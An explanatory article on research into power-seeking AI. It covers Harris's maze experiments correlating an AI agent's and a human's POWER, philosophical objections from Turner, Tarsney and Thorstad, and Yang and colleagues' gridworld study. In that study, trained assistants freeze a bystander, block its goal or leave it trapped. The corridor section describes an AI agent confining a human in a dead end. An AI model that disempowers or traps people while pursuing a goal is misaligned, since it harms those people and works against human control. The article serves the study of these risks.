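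A rise followed by a fall would not be enough evidence in the maze, because an agent walking between two distant cells will often pass through the middle anyway. A better test would make the agent move before it learns its goal. If it then went to the centre and waited, it would be choosing that position because it is useful for many possible goals.

### A dominant AI and a frozen human

Harris's assumption that the AI learns far faster than the human also rules out evenly matched players. One reader asked about chess and Go, where a player with pieces in the centre can respond to whatever the opponent does. Harris replied that the definition is of little use for such games, since it could only represent a human playing against a superintelligent AI.

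For very short-sighted agents that can overlap, the earlier formulas also give α without this dominance. If both agents train against a partner that moves at random, neither can predict the other, and Agent A's POWER follows the same formula as Agent H's, with their numbers of options swapped. On the three-by-three grid, α is then about −0.95, compared with about −0.6 when Agent A knows Agent H's policy.

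The AI's dominance makes α less negative in this case, because an agent that can predict its partner no longer loses POWER when the partner has more options. Agent H has the same POWER whether Agent A is dominant or an equal, but Agent A has more when it is dominant. A less negative α therefore doesn't mean that the human faces a weaker AI.

The blocked corridor result probably depends more on Agent H being unable to keep learning. If it could, it might leave the dead end earlier or stand in the exit itself. It could still get caught if Agent A were close enough, but this might happen in fewer states.

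The model also leaves out imperfect information. A reader imagined two agents that want to build exactly the same house but cannot see into each other's minds. Each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other fails to finish the job, and they could end up fighting despite their shared goal. Harris called this another weak point of the model.

The measure has the same limitation. If two agents with identical reward functions fought and ruined the house, they would lose equally and α would still be 1. α can also be positive when agents conflict in some states, because it summarizes all the states at once. Harris gives the example of two friends playing Minecraft, who benefit from building together but cannot both mine the same block of gold.

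### Reward functions as stand-ins for goals

Turner's objection to equating rewards with goals also applies to Turner's own work. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post that had extended the power-seeking theorems beyond MDPs. Turner wrote that the post was "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", both because it confused rewards with goals and because real-world policies are not optimal.

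Harris anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to the first post. Because the agents' policies are exactly optimal, the reward function almost always determines a single policy for a given environment and discount factor, and so completely explains what the agent does. A utility function, the usual way to represent a goal in decision theory, could explain no more, so Harris can treat reward and utility as the same thing in this setting.

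This answer does not apply to trained systems. Training usually stops short of an optimal policy, and different policies can earn the same reward on the training tasks but behave differently elsewhere, so someone who knows the reward function still has to find out which policy training produced.

Turner and Tadepalli tried to avoid assuming optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), which Turner recommends as more realistic in a later note. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it to other outcomes. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to three. If every setting that sends the decision-maker through the first door has three variants that send it through the second, at least three quarters of the settings send it through the second door.

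Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is sufficient for power-seeking tendencies, and that many kinds of decision-making are retargetable, including some that involve learning. Their result covers imperfect agents, but it is still based on counting possible settings and doesn't establish which ones training is likely to produce. It also doesn't show that the correlations from the maze would hold for trained agents.

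The post with Turner's note also gives an example of how much the result depends on what goals can be about. An agent sees a two-by-two black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips a particular pixel first, it "dies" and its later actions have no effect. When goals concern only the state the agent ends up in, 16 out of every 17 rearrangements of a goal favour staying alive. When goals concern the whole sequence of images, the ratio is at least about 10²⁹ to 1. When goals can also concern the agent's own actions, the tendency to favour staying alive disappears.

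The maze results similarly depend on what kinds of goals are included when averaging over "all possible goals." Without blocking, α is negative when each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions and 0 when it depends only on the agent's own position.

### Usefulness and pursuit

Philosophers disagree about how well we can predict what agents will do from the usefulness of power. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are unknown, assuming only that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, that it could have any preferences, and that it is not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney defines the agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Under these assumptions, if one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction,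 the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices without further assumptions about goals. In the four-outcome version of the example used in the proof, Option 1 lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

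An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from option 1 and 5/6 from option 2. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from option 1 and 1/2 from option 2. With Harris's uniform rewards, the two options are exactly equal, at 0.6 each. Rewards that are mostly low with a few high values would favour option 2.

Some of the maze results are less affected by this problem. For very short-sighted agents that can overlap, an extra option for Agent A cannot lower Agent A's POWER or raise Agent H's. This holds for any reward distribution with a finite mean, as long as the rewards vary and are independent across joint states. In this case, choosing a uniform distribution doesn't affect the sign of α.

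Tarsney expects the thesis to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. In the maze, an agent with that power could reach almost any joint state and keep it. Agent A has less power than this because it controls its own position but can confine Agent H only in the dead end.

Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks power is probably at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, and calls for formal work on the question. Harris's α is one way to study it.

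Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and develops an argument that Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, had made in 2024. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

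Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. The maze experiments bear mainly on whether something like money would help an agent achieve its goals. The agents in the maze also have no separate scruples. Harming Agent H matters to Agent A, if at all, only through the random rewards attached to their positions.

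Thorstad's main formal target is the work of Turner and colleagues, who showed that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off their options. They also conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give little argument for this conjecture. Harris's blocked corridor is a small example of a far-sighted agent benefiting at another's expense, though not by accumulating resources.

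Thorstad also objects that counting options can give absurd predictions. Thorstad's example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that agents will tend to go there, so anyone worried about AI could simply build a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

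The same trick would work in the maze if a one-way door led from its 31 cells to a separate room with 93 cells, each with its own independent uniform reward. For three quarters of reward functions, the best cell would be in the room, so a far-sighted agent alone in the maze would usually leave for good. This would be true even if the 93 cells were identical in every respect anyone cared about.

Thorstad's third objection concerns goals that an agent could have had but doesn't. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have preferred to rob her. There are many more harmful things to do than helpful ones, but that does not make the person's kindness a matter of luck. Thorstad argues that the goals of an AI with reasonable training and some capacity for moral learning could likewise be far from random.

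This is a good reason not to read Harris's averages as forecasts, but it does not show that training will reliably produce good goals. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model could recognize the problem when asked about it, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do while carrying out a task. Tarsney adds that exact probabilities may matter little, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

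### A later study with many layouts

No outside group appears to have published a direct replication of Harris's maze experiments. Yang and colleagues studied a related question with a trained AI assistant, and their design addresses several weaknesses of the maze. Their five-by-five grids contain a user, a bystander, the assistant, and boxes that can block people's way. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities.

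The researchers measured empowerment instead of POWER. A person's empowerment is high if their next three actions strongly influence the state that follows. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under one that acted at random. If training lowered it, they counted the bystander as disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Disempowerment when it maximizes the user's empowerment | Disempowerment when it infers the user's goal |
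|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave significantly different rates only for the two more capable types of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

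Some of the behaviour resembles the blocked corridor. One assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it, though not consistently across training runs. In a third case, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not help the user.

These results are closer to evidence about behaviour than Harris's, because the assistant learned through training and the researchers measured empowerment along the paths the agents took. But the bystander again follows a fixed policy, and the assistant is trying to help someone rather than pursuing an unrelated goal. Any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, also counts as disempowerment. An assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might therefore score around 50%, which makes the 96% much stronger evidence of disempowerment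 than most of the other rates.

### Checking the results with POWERplay

Gladstone AI released POWERplay, the code behind the experiments, on 24 October 2022. It runs on an ordinary computer and comes with worked examples, saved results and a tool that can regenerate any figure from the three posts. Gladstone AI expected a graduate student with some Python experience to start reproducing the experiments within an hour and to have new results within a week.

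Regenerating the figures would show that the published code produces the published results, but any error in the code would be repeated rather than revealed. A stronger check would be to write a separate program for the seven-by-seven maze, which has fewer than a thousand joint states, and compare its results for very short-sighted agents with the formulas.

Harris and Suo suggest several further experiments, including different reward distributions and seed policies. They would particularly like to find settings in which misalignment does not occur, since these might offer hints about how to prevent it. The following reruns would be especially informative:

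- Make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell. Without blocking, α should then be exactly 0, which would test the code. With the no-overlap rule on, any remaining correlation would come from the agents getting in each other's way.
- Use sparse rewards, or rewards that follow a power law, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Harris and Suo consider these more realistic. For very short-sighted agents that can overlap, α should stay negative. For far-sighted agents, blocking might become more valuable, because fewer joint states would be nearly as good as the best one.
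- Train Agent H against other seed policies, including one that tries to trap it. If Agent H then avoided the dead end, the corridor result would depend heavily on the human's lack of preparation.
- Generate many random mazes, varying size and layout separately, and report α for all of them. This would show whether the published maze is typical.
- Increase γ from 0.9 in steps that lengthen the planning horizon evenly. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 moves the average weight from 10 steps ahead to about 11, but going from 0.98 to 0.99 moves it from 50 to 100. Equal steps in γ could therefore make a gradual change look abrupt, which might explain the sudden appearance of the blocking effect.
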